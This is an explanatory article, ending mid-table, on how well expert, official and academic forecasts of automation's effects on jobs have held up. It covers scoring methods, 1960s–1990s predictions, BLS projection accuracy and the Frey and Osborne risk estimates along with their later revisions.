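# The track record of expert and executive forecasts about automation's effects

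## What automation forecasts predict and how they are scored

Automation forecasts are predictions about machines taking over work that people do. Economists, government statisticians, consultants, executives and panels of AI researchers have made them for decades. Most readers want to know how many jobs will go, but many of the forecasts are about something else. A *capability forecast* predicts what a machine will be able to do by a given date. An *adoption forecast* predicts how widely people will use a technology by a given date. Only an *employment forecast* predicts how many jobs will exist, or how many the economy will lose or gain, by a given date. A forecaster can be right about the machines and badly wrong about the jobs, because several steps lie between a machine being able to do some work and a change in the number of jobs.

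### From a capable machine to a changed number of jobs

Suppose a country has 10,000 lease checkers. Tenants pay them $100 to read a rental contract and point out unlawful clauses. Each checker handles 500 contracts a year, so tenants buy 5 million checks a year. The job has 20 tasks that take equal time. Some are *routine tasks*, which follow explicit rules, such as comparing the deposit with the legal limit. Others, such as judging whether a vague clause is unfair, follow no such rules. Economists have long used this distinction to predict where computers replace labour, since a programmer can write down the rules for routine tasks. The distinction has become less useful because, as Hyee notes in *Technological change and the labour market*, a chapter for the OECD, AI can increasingly do non-routine mental work as well.

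Suppose new software could perform or speed up 12 of the occupation's 20 tasks. The occupation's *exposure* is then 60%. Exposure is the share of tasks that a technology could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. For real American jobs, researchers usually take the tasks from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills of almost 1,000 occupations, and rate each one. The ratings depend on how the rater defines exposure. Some researchers count a task as exposed if software could halve the time it takes. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) instead defines exposure as the share of a task's content that AI could perform, and adds that exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome". In *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, the US research organisation Equitable Growth calls the scores conjecture because they depend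 on their makers' assumptions about how a job breaks down into tasks.

Five years later the checkers use the software for half of the exposed work, which is 30% of their working time. Small firms find the subscription too expensive, and insurers want a person to read certain clauses. Lee (2026) stresses in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, that capability does not imply adoption. Under the framework in *Beyond Exposure*, the machine must also be profitable compared with the particular worker it would assist or replace. The number of tasks in the job matters too. Imas (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm still needs the worker if 19 other human tasks remain, but it saves the whole wage if this task is the last one. Adoption could therefore stay low for years and then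 jump, so a straight line through past data is a poor way to forecast it.

Where the checkers use the software, it cuts the time they spend by two thirds. Multiplying the steps gives 60% × 50% × 2/3 = 20%, so one fifth of the work, equivalent to 2,000 full-time jobs, has moved from people to machines. This shift, before counting any new jobs, is called *displacement*. If nothing else changed, 8,000 checkers would remain.

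But each check now takes a fifth less labour. If wages are the whole cost and firms compete, the price falls from $100 to $80, and tenants who would not pay $100 start to buy. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives that when output per worker rises by 1%, employment in the industry changes by about the elasticity minus one, in per cent. Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Each lease checker can now handle 625 contracts instead of 500, a rise of 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises from 10,000 to 10,000 × 1.25^0.5, or about 11,180.

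The software also creates new work, because someone has to audit its mistakes and landlords start asking for contracts that will pass a check. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect, because new tasks bring labour back into production. If this adds 300 jobs, the *net employment effect*, the jobs a technology creates minus the jobs it removes, is 1,480 extra jobs in an occupation with 60% exposure.

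Small changes to the assumptions reverse the sign:

| | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5, but wages are half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Displacement | 2,000 jobs | 2,000 jobs | 2,000 jobs |
| New price of a check | $80 | $80 | $90 |
| Checks bought per year | 6.99 million | 5.59 million | 5.86 million |
| Jobs from higher demand | 3,180 | 940 | 1,370 |
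| Jobs from new tasks | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Net employment effect | +1,480 | −760 | −330 |

The elasticity also changes as prices fall. In Bessen's model, a price cut brings in many new uses when a high price has kept most customers out, but few once people have most of what they want. The same occupation can therefore grow in one decade and shrink in another, even if technical progress is equally steady in both. The model covers only the affected industry. Tenants who spend more on lease checks may spend less on something else, and a count for the whole economy would have to include jobs in those other industries.

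Employers can also use the time automation saves to improve the quality of the work. Imas describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and each task's quality rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. If software took over all 12 exposed tasks, a lease checker would have 2.5 times as many hours for each of the other eight. Output would then rise even if the software did its tasks only about 55% as well as the checker had. The assumption of proportional improvement is generous to automation, since few real tasks improve that much with extra time, but the model shows why partial automation can make a worker more valuable.

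### Scoring a forecast

The forecast "AI will transform lease checking" can never turn out false. Lee argues that a testable forecast has to specify the outcome, the level at which to measure it (task, firm, occupation or country) and the horizon, or how far ahead it predicts. A *resolution criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true, such as "the national labour force survey for December 2030 will show fewer than 10,000 lease checkers".

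Forecasting tournaments use questions of this type. One example, from Long Now's (2015) account of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, is whether there will be less Arctic sea ice next summer than last summer. A US intelligence research agency put about 500 such questions to thousands of amateurs between 2011 and 2015. The *superforecasters* are generalists whom researchers chose for their high accuracy in past tournaments.

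The usual measure for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst made three forecasts about the lease checkers in 2025, and events followed the first column of the table above.

| Event by the end of 2030 | Stated probability | What happened | Squared gap |
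|---|---|---|---|
| Software can perform or speed up at least 12 of the 20 tasks | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Checkers use it for at least 60% of the exposed work | 70% | No, 50% | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Fewer than 10,000 people work as lease checkers | 40% | No, 11,480 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

The analyst's average score is 0.66 / 3 = 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from the adoption forecast, which is a good reason to score capability, adoption and employment separately.

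Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower is better. An analyst who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Published versions of the score differ. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) adds up the squared gaps over every possible outcome, halves the total by convention and puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Without the halving and the minus sign, the analyst's 70% forecast would have an expected score of 0.42.

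*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), describe a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down Obamacare. The court upheld the law, and a prominent columnist declared the market wrong, although it had given the law a 25% chance of surviving. Judging calibration takes dozens of forecasts, preferably about unrelated events. Automation forecasters rarely make that many, and a single recession can push all the employment figures they forecast in the same direction.

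Many forecasts give a number with no probability attached. The natural way to score them is to compare their error with that of a simple rule. A forecast of 8,000 lease checkers was off by 3,480, while a forecast of no change was off by 1,480.

A *conditional forecast* predicts what will follow if a stated event happens, for example that fewer than 8,000 checkers will remain if software can do 18 of the 20 tasks by 2030. If the software can't do that many by then, nobody can score the forecast. Conditional forecasts can still show where people disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of what AI systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread. The study asked people how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what economic outcomes they expected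 under each. Two people may both expect 10,000 lease checkers to remain, one because she expects weak software, though she thinks strong software would eliminate many jobs, and the other because he expects strong software to have little effect.

A researcher who ranks occupations by risk may not predict any total, but others can still test the ranking. Suppose four occupations have risk scores of 80, 60, 40 and 10, and their employment then changes by −5%, +15%, +4% and +12%. The riskier occupation grew less in four of the six possible pairs, compared with three expected on average by chance. This is weak support for the ranking, and adding ten points to every occupation's growth would not change it. Hyee describes a larger test of this kind, in which Georgieff and Milanez compared automation-risk estimates for 2012 with employment growth up to 2019 in 38 occupations across 21 countries.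 They tested two things, and a ranking can be right about only one of them: whether employment grew less in high-risk countries than in other countries, and whether it grew less in high-risk occupations than in others in the same country.

### Why employment forecasts are hard to score

The net employment effect is harder to measure than the number of lease checkers in 2030. It is the difference between that number and the number there would have been without the software, which nobody can observe. In the invented example nothing else changed, so the software caused the whole rise of 1,480. In a real country, a boom in renting might by itself have raised the number to 12,500. The software would then have reduced employment by 1,020 jobs, even though the total still rose.

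Researchers try to estimate a technology's effect by following occupations with high and low exposure to it over time and attributing the difference in their trends to the technology. Economists at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, use this approach and note that if unemployment rose equally for all workers, they would not attribute the rise to AI. The method can also overstate the harm. When displaced workers take jobs in less exposed occupations, employment in the comparison group grows, which widens the difference between the two groups.

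High-exposure occupations also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, and exposure to tariffs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a fall in hiring after that date has at least two possible causes. Lee adds that causation can run the other way. A shortage of lease checkers might push up wages and lead firms to buy the software, and a careless analyst would then credit the software with the higher wages.

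Agencies publish the statistics late and revise them repeatedly, and fewer people answer the surveys than used to. Agencies can also easily miss new kinds of work. If the 300 people who audit the software appear under another job title, the official count of lease checkers leaves them out and comes to 11,180.

A forecast can be scored only if it is clear enough to check, and many are not. Some have no date. Others call jobs "at risk" without giving a probability. Frey and Osborne put 47% of US jobs at "high risk", which they defined as a probability above 70%, but popular retellings dropped that threshold. Without a number, readers supply very different ones. Tetlock and Gardner tell how American intelligence analysts in 1951 called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, their answers ranged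 from 20% to 80%. A slide in Tetlock's *How Much Better Can We Get* (2016) gives a range of 11% to 83% for "risky" and 2% to 56% for "could happen". "At risk" also leaves the event unclear. It could mean that a machine may become able to do the job, that an employer may buy the machine, or that the job may disappear. The first two happened to the lease checkers while their numbers grew.

### Who makes the forecasts

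Forecasters have used very different methods. From the 1960s to the 1990s, prominent thinkers and commissions based their predictions on the machines of their day, while government statisticians projected employment for each occupation. Academics later estimated what share of whole jobs computers could take over, and after large language models arrived, researchers began to score individual tasks instead. Survey organisations ask employers how many people they plan to hire or let go. Technology leaders make predictions in interviews and essays, often about products their own companies sell. Researchers also ask panels of AI specialists what machines will be able to do, and panels of economists and superforecasters what will happen to jobs, wages and growth.

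## Forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s and official job projections

### Simon's two forecasts for 1985

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Early programs, some of them his own, had proved logical theorems and solved puzzles by methods modelled on human reasoning, and he expected rapid progress from there. This capability forecast had clearly failed by 1985, when computers handled payrolls and controlled machine tools but no machine could clean a hotel room or hold an ordinary conversation.

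Simon's employment forecasts were much more cautious. In a 1960 essay on the corporation of 1985, he expected machines to be capable of doing any job in it, but he did not expect mass unemployment. He reasoned from comparative advantage that even if machines are better than people at everything, employers gain by giving people the work where their disadvantage is smallest, provided wages adjust. He thought factory and clerical work would decline and a larger share of people would work in face-to-face services.

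US employment rose from about 66 million in 1960 to 107 million in 1985. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) reports US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures showing that service jobs grew by 47% between 1960 and 1975 and jobs for operators and labourers by only 11%, much as Simon had expected. Clerical jobs grew by 57%, which he had not expected. The growth in total employment supports his economics less than it appears to, because his argument was about an economy with machines that could do any job, and no such machines existed in 1985.

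### The automation scare of the 1960s

Many of Simon's contemporaries were more alarmed. Francis Sayre, the dean of Washington's cathedral, said automation worried him more than nuclear war. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes optimists and pessimists as equally certain that a revolution was coming.

In March 1964 a committee of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Unemployment had stayed above 5% for years while output grew, and they took this as a sign that the process had begun. They believed jobs could no longer distribute income, so they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. The memorandum gave no date or number to check its forecast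 against, but unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and employment grew by more than 8 million. A tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped, which suggests that weak demand had caused much of the earlier unemployment.

Experts at the time also took the threat seriously. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer successive questionnaires separately and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Gordon and Helmer recruited 82 respondents, about half of them staff or consultants of their own institute, RAND, and divided them into six panels. For many possible developments, each expert's answers yielded a year by which the expert thought the development had a 50% chance of happening.

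The automation panel's median forecast for widespread automatic decision-making in management was 1979. Its members expected automatic translation with correct grammar by then, about four decades too early. They also expected that by the end of the 1970s shops would have direct links to banks for checking credit, a more routine task than translation, and card companies did build such links in that decade.

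The same panel expected automation of office work and services to displace 25% of the current workforce between 1974 and 1979. It is unclear from the wording whether this meant office and service workers or all workers. Clerical employment grew by 57% between 1960 and 1975. This does not strictly refute a displacement forecast, but if machines had taken over a quarter of clerical work by 1975, the total amount of that work would have had to double since 1960. Almost all the panellists called unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but most thought that measures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption.

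Agreement among the experts was a poor indicator of accuracy. Another panel estimated when the use of drugs to change personality would be widespread and socially accepted. Its median answer moved from 2050 in an early round to 1983 in the last, and the range of answers narrowed. Gordon and Helmer warned that changes in the wording and in the panel's membership may have contributed to such shifts.

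The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress had created in 1964, rejected the memorandum's view in its 1966 report. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. The commission found that productivity growth had risen since the war, but saw no sudden break of the kind the memorandum implied. It wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and argued that unemployment had stayed high because demand had grown too slowly to absorb both higher productivity and a growing labour force.

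The commission also published BLS's first detailed occupational projections, which ran to 1975. BLS expected total employment to grow by 33% from 1960, and it grew by 31%. Of the 76 detailed occupations that Rosenthal could compare, 64 moved in the projected direction.

### Leontief, Duchin and Rifkin

The next wave of concern came with cheap computers. The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief warned in Scientific American in 1982 that an economy could suffer when displaced workers lost their purchasing power, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Autor and Salomons's *Robocalypse Now* quotes his 1983 comparison of workers to the farm horses that tractors had replaced.

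Leontief and Faye Duchin then built an input-output model of US labour needs up to 2000, published in 1986. Such a model starts from final purchases and traces the work needed to supply them back through the suppliers. Let d be the list of final purchases, x the output of each industry, and A a table of how much of each industry's product goes into a dollar's worth of each product. Output must cover both the inputs industries use and final purchases, so x = Ax + d, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's output by the workers it needs per dollar of output gives the number of jobs.

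Suppose buyers want $100 million of cars. Making each dollar of cars takes 30 cents of steel, and making each dollar of steel takes 10 cents of steel, so steelmakers must produce $33.3 million. If carmakers need 5 workers per million dollars of output and steelmakers need 6, total employment is 500 + 200 = 700 workers. If robots cut the carmakers' requirement to 4 workers per million dollars, the total falls to 600.

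Leontief and Duchin examined manufacturing, office work, education and health care in detail, and counted the extra workers who would build the new equipment. They compared a future in which technology stayed at its 1980 level with one in which automation spread quickly. The automated economy would need over 20 million fewer workers, or nearly 12%, to produce the same goods in 2000. They nevertheless concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment if the economy made a smooth transition to the new technology.

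Their most visible error was expecting office automation to cut the clerical share of employment steeply by 2000. According to Rosenthal's figures, clerical jobs grew by 27% between 1980 and 1990, faster than total employment, and by 21% between 1984 and 1995, at almost exactly the same rate as total employment. Offices either bought the machines more slowly than the model assumed or used them to produce more paperwork.

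The 20 million figure assumes that final purchases stay fixed, so it estimates displacement without allowing for the extra demand that lower prices can bring, as they did for the lease checkers. Unemployment in 2000 was 4%, so the conclusion about unemployment was more accurate than the occupational detail behind it.

In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on economic policy, argued that computers were cutting labour in farming, factories and services at once, and that the new knowledge industries were too small to absorb the people who lost their jobs. He wrote that more than 90 million jobs in a US labour force of 124 million were potentially vulnerable to machines. Over the next five years, US employment rose from about 125 million to 137 million. Factory employment fell from about 17 million in 1995 to 12.8 million in 2024, although trade with China caused part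 of the decline. Rifkin allowed several decades for the whole change, so some of his forecast cannot yet be judged.

Rifkin's figure of 90 million was closer to a count of jobs exposed to automation than to a forecast of employment. Automation had displaced workers on a large scale before without leaving most people jobless. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, notes that farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. He argues that automation also raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, and that counting lost jobs leaves out this effect.

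### How BLS projects jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published numerical projections since 1960 and has scored many of them itself. Its economists first project the labour force from population forecasts and the share of each age group that will work or look for work. They then project the output of the whole economy and use an input-output model, much like Leontief's, to estimate what each industry must produce. They divide this by expected output per hour to get employment by industry, then use a large table of industries and occupations to estimate the number of jobs for accountants, welders and other occupations. Technology affects the projections mainly through expected output per hour and through this table, which analysts adjust when they expect an industry to need more or fewer people in an occupation.

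BLS ties its projections of total employment to the size of the labour force and assumes full employment in the final year. The projections therefore cannot predict mass technological unemployment, and the accuracy of their totals is not evidence against that outcome. They can still be used to test whether forecasters can tell which occupations will grow.

The newest results come from BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, dated April 2026. The table compares them with earlier evaluations, including *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas 2005), a study of the 1988–2000 projections done under contract with BLS. The last column gives the sum, in percentage points, of the gaps between each detailed occupation's projected and actual share of employment. The second number in that column is the same sum for a projection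 that assumes no occupation's share would change.

| Period | Evaluation | Direction right | Employment growth, projected / actual | Gap in shares, BLS / no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–24 | BLS | 86% of 22 broad groups | 6.5% / 12.9% | 19.6 / 21.1 |
| 2012–22 | BLS | 77% of 22 broad groups | 10.8% / 13.2% | 17.1 / 17.8 |
| 2008–18 | BLS | 78% of occupations | 10.1% / 6.7% | 14.7 / 15.8 |
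| 2002–12 | BLS | 84% of occupations | – | – |
| 1988–2000 | Stekler and Thomas | 8 of 9 broad groups | – | 15.3 / 16.9 |
| 1984–95 | Rosenthal | 72% of 348 occupations | 15% / 22% | – |
| 1980–90 | Rosenthal | 81% of 132 occupations | 19% / 20% | – |
| 1970–80 | Rosenthal | 78% of 64 occupations | – | – |
| 1960–75 | Rosenthal | 84% of 76 occupations | 33% / 31% | – |

BLS predicted the direction of employment change for occupational groups only slightly better than a forecast of growth everywhere would have, and for industries it did worse. Four of the 22 broad occupational groups shrank between 2014 and 2024, so forecasting growth for every group would have been right for 18 of them (82%), one fewer than BLS got right. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that the Bureau got the direction right for 11 of 16 major sectors (69%). Only mining shrank, so forecasting growth for every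 sector would have been right for 15. Manufacturing was among the sectors BLS got wrong. It projected a slight decline to 11.4 million jobs, but the sector had 12.8 million in 2024.

In the four oldest sets in the table, projected employment in a detailed occupation was off by 21% to 24% on average. Errors were much larger for small occupations than for large ones. In the 1984–95 set, the average error was 12% for occupations with at least 500,000 workers and 29% for those with fewer than 100,000. Rosenthal found no improvement in accuracy over time, despite better data and models.

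Whether BLS projections are more accurate than simple extrapolation depends on the extrapolation. They are always more accurate than assuming that each occupation's share of jobs stays the same, but only slightly, with a total gap in the last column that is 4% to 9% smaller. Half the gap is the share of jobs that a projection puts in the wrong occupation. For 2014–24, that share was about 9.8% for BLS, compared with 10.6% for a forecast of no change in the occupational mix.

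BLS also beat a trend line in 12 of the 16 sectors for 2014–24, but the line was easy to beat. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, it runs through the ten years before the starting date, which in this case included the Great Recession. The trend line projected 3.5 million construction jobs in 2024, but the industry had 8.2 million. Stekler and Thomas used a fairer benchmark for the 1988–2000 set, repeating each industry's growth over the previous twelve years. BLS correctly picked 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, compared with 13 for the extrapolation. Across all 174 industries, both rankings had a 0.64 correlation with actual growth. BLS did better than the extrapolation on broad occupational groups, with an average error of 5.9% against 13.8%.

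### Where the official projections went wrong

Some errors came from expecting too much automation. Stekler and Thomas report an earlier BLS finding that employment in many occupations grew more than projected because the automation analysts had expected by 2000 did not occur. Other projections were too high. Of the 96 occupations for which BLS got the direction of change wrong in 1984–95, 80 were projected to grow but shrank. Rosenthal suspected that BLS was reluctant to project declines, and BLS later projected many more of them. Veneri (1997) traced the largest share of the error in that set to expected changes in the mix of occupations within industries, the step where a new machine would matter most.

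In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market*, Heppner (2025) finds that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) often gets the direction of change right but has historically underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. He says BLS has the most difficulty with technological shifts. For example, it projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but the number grew by 553%.

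Many large errors in job projections had nothing to do with automation. BLS projected that professional jobs would grow by 18% in the 1980s, but they grew by 37%. One reason was that the Department of Education expected college enrolment to fall with the number of young people. Colleges recruited older students instead, and so needed more teachers. Such errors can spread to other forecasts. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections*, describe analysts in the early 1980s who predicted a shift towards low-skilled work based partly on BLS figures.

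The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) normally assumes that technology will keep changing at about its past pace, and departs from this only when it has convincing evidence. It believes this assumption has generally worked well because employers take time to work new technology into their business, but accepts that AI could speed up progress. Its projections for 2025–35 come with a separate table that sorts occupations into four categories of AI exposure.

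### Whether the famous failures are typical

A fair objection to any list like this is that people remember spectacular failures and forget sound forecasts. Simon's sentence about "any work" is far better known than his prediction that people would keep their jobs, and the 1966 commission deserves to be better known for its findings. *Own the Machine* (1964), an article about proposals for separating income from work, mentions that the Research Institute of America told its corporate clients national output would nearly double by 1980. Hardly anyone now cites that forecast, but if it was in constant prices, it came close, since output grew by about 80% after inflation.

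Selective examples can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future* (2020) reports that many predictions in Gordon and Helmer's study came true, including artificial organs. A fair score would also count failed predictions, such as the permanent moon base that the study's panels expected by 1984.

The BLS record is the best check on both biases, because the Bureau evaluates whole sets of projections, including unremarkable ones. It did not evaluate the 2010–20 set, however, because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data. In the sets it did evaluate, the typical forecast was much less wrong than Rifkin's, but only slightly better than assuming that the mix of jobs would stay the same.

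The forecasters who expected employment to keep growing have a better record than those who expected mass unemployment. But they all forecast the same economy over overlapping decades, so their successes count as far fewer independent tests than there were forecasts. Machines could also do only a limited part of human work throughout that time.

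## Estimates of whole jobs at risk, from Frey and Osborne onward

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, tried to estimate what would happen if computers moved into work they had never done before. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two". A journal published it in 2017. Governments cited the paper, and by August 2019 it had more than 4,100 citations and other researchers had applied its scores to jobs in Germany, Japan, South Africa and dozens of other countries.

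### The routine-task approach

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had already developed a method for predicting which jobs computers would affect. It classifies tasks as routine or non-routine, and as mental or manual. Most office and sales work counts as routine mental work, and most factory work as routine manual work. Management and the professions count as non-routine mental work, and cleaning, cooking and personal care as non-routine manual work. The method predicts that computers will replace people in routine work and make non-routine mental work more productive.

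Frey and Osborne thought earlier work underestimated what computers could now do. Levy and Murnane had written in 2004 that a left turn against oncoming traffic involves too many factors for anyone to reduce it to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task outside three "bottlenecks": handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on social skills such as persuasion and care. They expected these bottlenecks to protect jobs for the next decade or two.

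### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne took their data from O*NET. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the task lists of 70 occupations and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do each job, assuming that enough data was available. An occupation got a 1 only if they considered every task automatable, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations whose labels they felt surest about. The 37 that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants, while surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters were among those that got a 0.

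To extend these judgements to other jobs, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET traits to represent the bottlenecks. Three concern physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions. Two concern creativity: originality and knowledge of fine arts. The other four are social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. O*NET rates the level of each trait that a job needs, except for cramped positions, where it records how often they occur. Screwing in a light bulb, for example, needs a low level of manual dexterity, and open-heart surgery needs a high one.

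Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to the 70 labels. The model gives each occupation a number f, which is higher the more its nine ratings resemble those of occupations labelled 1. It converts f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−f), so an f of 0 gives 50% and an f of 0.85 gives 70%. In the simplest version, logistic regression, f is a weighted sum of the nine ratings. They preferred a Gaussian process, a more flexible method in which the effect of one rating can depend on the others.

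Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, using 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and another labelled not automatable, the model ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the simple version and 50% for guessing. The test showed that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that the labels were right, because it compared the model only with those labels.

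Frey and Osborne then calculated scores for all 702 occupations with usable data, including the original 70. Some scores differed sharply from the experts' labels. Waiters had been labelled 0 but scored 0.94, and surveyors had been labelled 1 but scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 0.7 as high-risk and those below 0.3 as low-risk. In 2010, 47% of American workers were in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk ones and 33% in low-risk ones.

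A score of 0.9 therefore means that an occupation's ratings closely resemble those of jobs the experts considered fully automatable. It does not mean that the job has a 90% chance of disappearing by a given year, because the calculation did not include a time frame.

### How the total moves with the cut-off

Frey and Osborne's 47% includes every carpenter but no hotel maids, because the cut-off is 0.7 and carpenters score 0.72 while maids score 0.69. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) recalculates the total with other cut-offs and also tries two simpler models on the same 70 labelled occupations.

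| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logistic regression | Non-linear logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

Their figure at a threshold of 0.7 is 48.2% rather than 47%, probably because they left out the self-employed. Nothing in the method favours 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.9, so the same scores could have produced a headline of about three jobs in five at 0.6 or one in three at 0.9.

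Most scores lie near 0 or 1, with few in between. Frey and Osborne interpreted this pattern as two waves of automation, separated by a "technological plateau" during which engineers would work on the bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think the gap is much more likely to be a by-product of the method, because this type of model tends to push scores towards the extremes and the experts had rated about half of the occupations they assessed as 1 and the rest as 0.

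High-risk occupations also required more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, with average ratings of 36 and 22 on a scale of 0 to 100. If dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, jobs that need more of it should have lower risk scores. Coelli and Borland found that the three physical traits had no clear relation to the experts' labels and a positive relation to the final scores. They suggest this is because jobs that need dexterity tend to need less originality, negotiation and persuasion. The scores therefore mainly separate jobs by the creative and social skills they require, and roofers (0.90) and manicurists (0.95) are rated easier to automate than most office managers.

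### Why later estimates fell to 9% and 14%

Researchers who applied Frey and Osborne's scores directly to other countries estimated that 35% of jobs were at risk in Finland and 59% in Germany. All of them relied on the same 70 labels, so their results add no new evidence about what machines can do.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that employers usually automate tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whose probability was 0.92, the share is 4%.

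Arntz and her colleagues applied Frey and Osborne's scores to individual workers in the Survey of Adult Skills, in which the OECD asks people what they do at work. The survey records only broad occupations, so each American respondent could match several scores. The researchers first weighted each person's possible scores equally and fitted a model that predicted the score from the person's tasks, education, pay and employer. They then gave more weight to the scores closest to the prediction and refitted the model, repeating these two steps until the weights stopped changing. In the final model, only 9% of American workers had a risk of automation of at least 70%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with national figures ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria and Germany.

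Only part of the fall from 47% to 9% comes from accounting for differences in tasks within occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, report that with everything else held equal, this lowers the US figure from 38% to 9%.

Coelli and Borland doubt even that explanation. They think the figure fell mainly because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups and covers a limited set of tasks, which blurs real differences between occupations. Suppose a group contains two equally large occupations, with scores of 0.95 and 0.35. Half of the group's workers are then at high risk, meaning a score above 0.7. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, every worker gets a score of about 0.65, and the share at high risk drops to zero even though the average risk is the same.

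Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) tried to reduce this problem in the OECD's next estimate, *Automation, skills use and training*. They used the same survey with a finer classification of occupations, and chose questions that matched Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks more closely. They put 14% of jobs at high risk on average, from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia. According to the OECD, their figure for the United States was 10%. The finer classification barely raised the American figure, so broad occupational groups may not be the whole explanation, and the survey's limited questions about tasks remain a possible cause.

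All three estimates depend on the 2013 labels, because none of the later researchers asked engineers to judge the 70 occupations again. The lower figures correct the arithmetic of the first estimate but rely on the same judgments about what machines can do.

### Employment in high-risk occupations

Two studies compared the risk scores with what happened to jobs before the pandemic. Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores on American data. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez tested Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores on data from 21 countries, and the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises their findings.

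| | Coelli and Borland | Georgieff and Milanez |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013–18 | 2012–19 |
| Jobs compared | 701 occupations, with larger ones counting more | 38 broad occupations, all counting equally |
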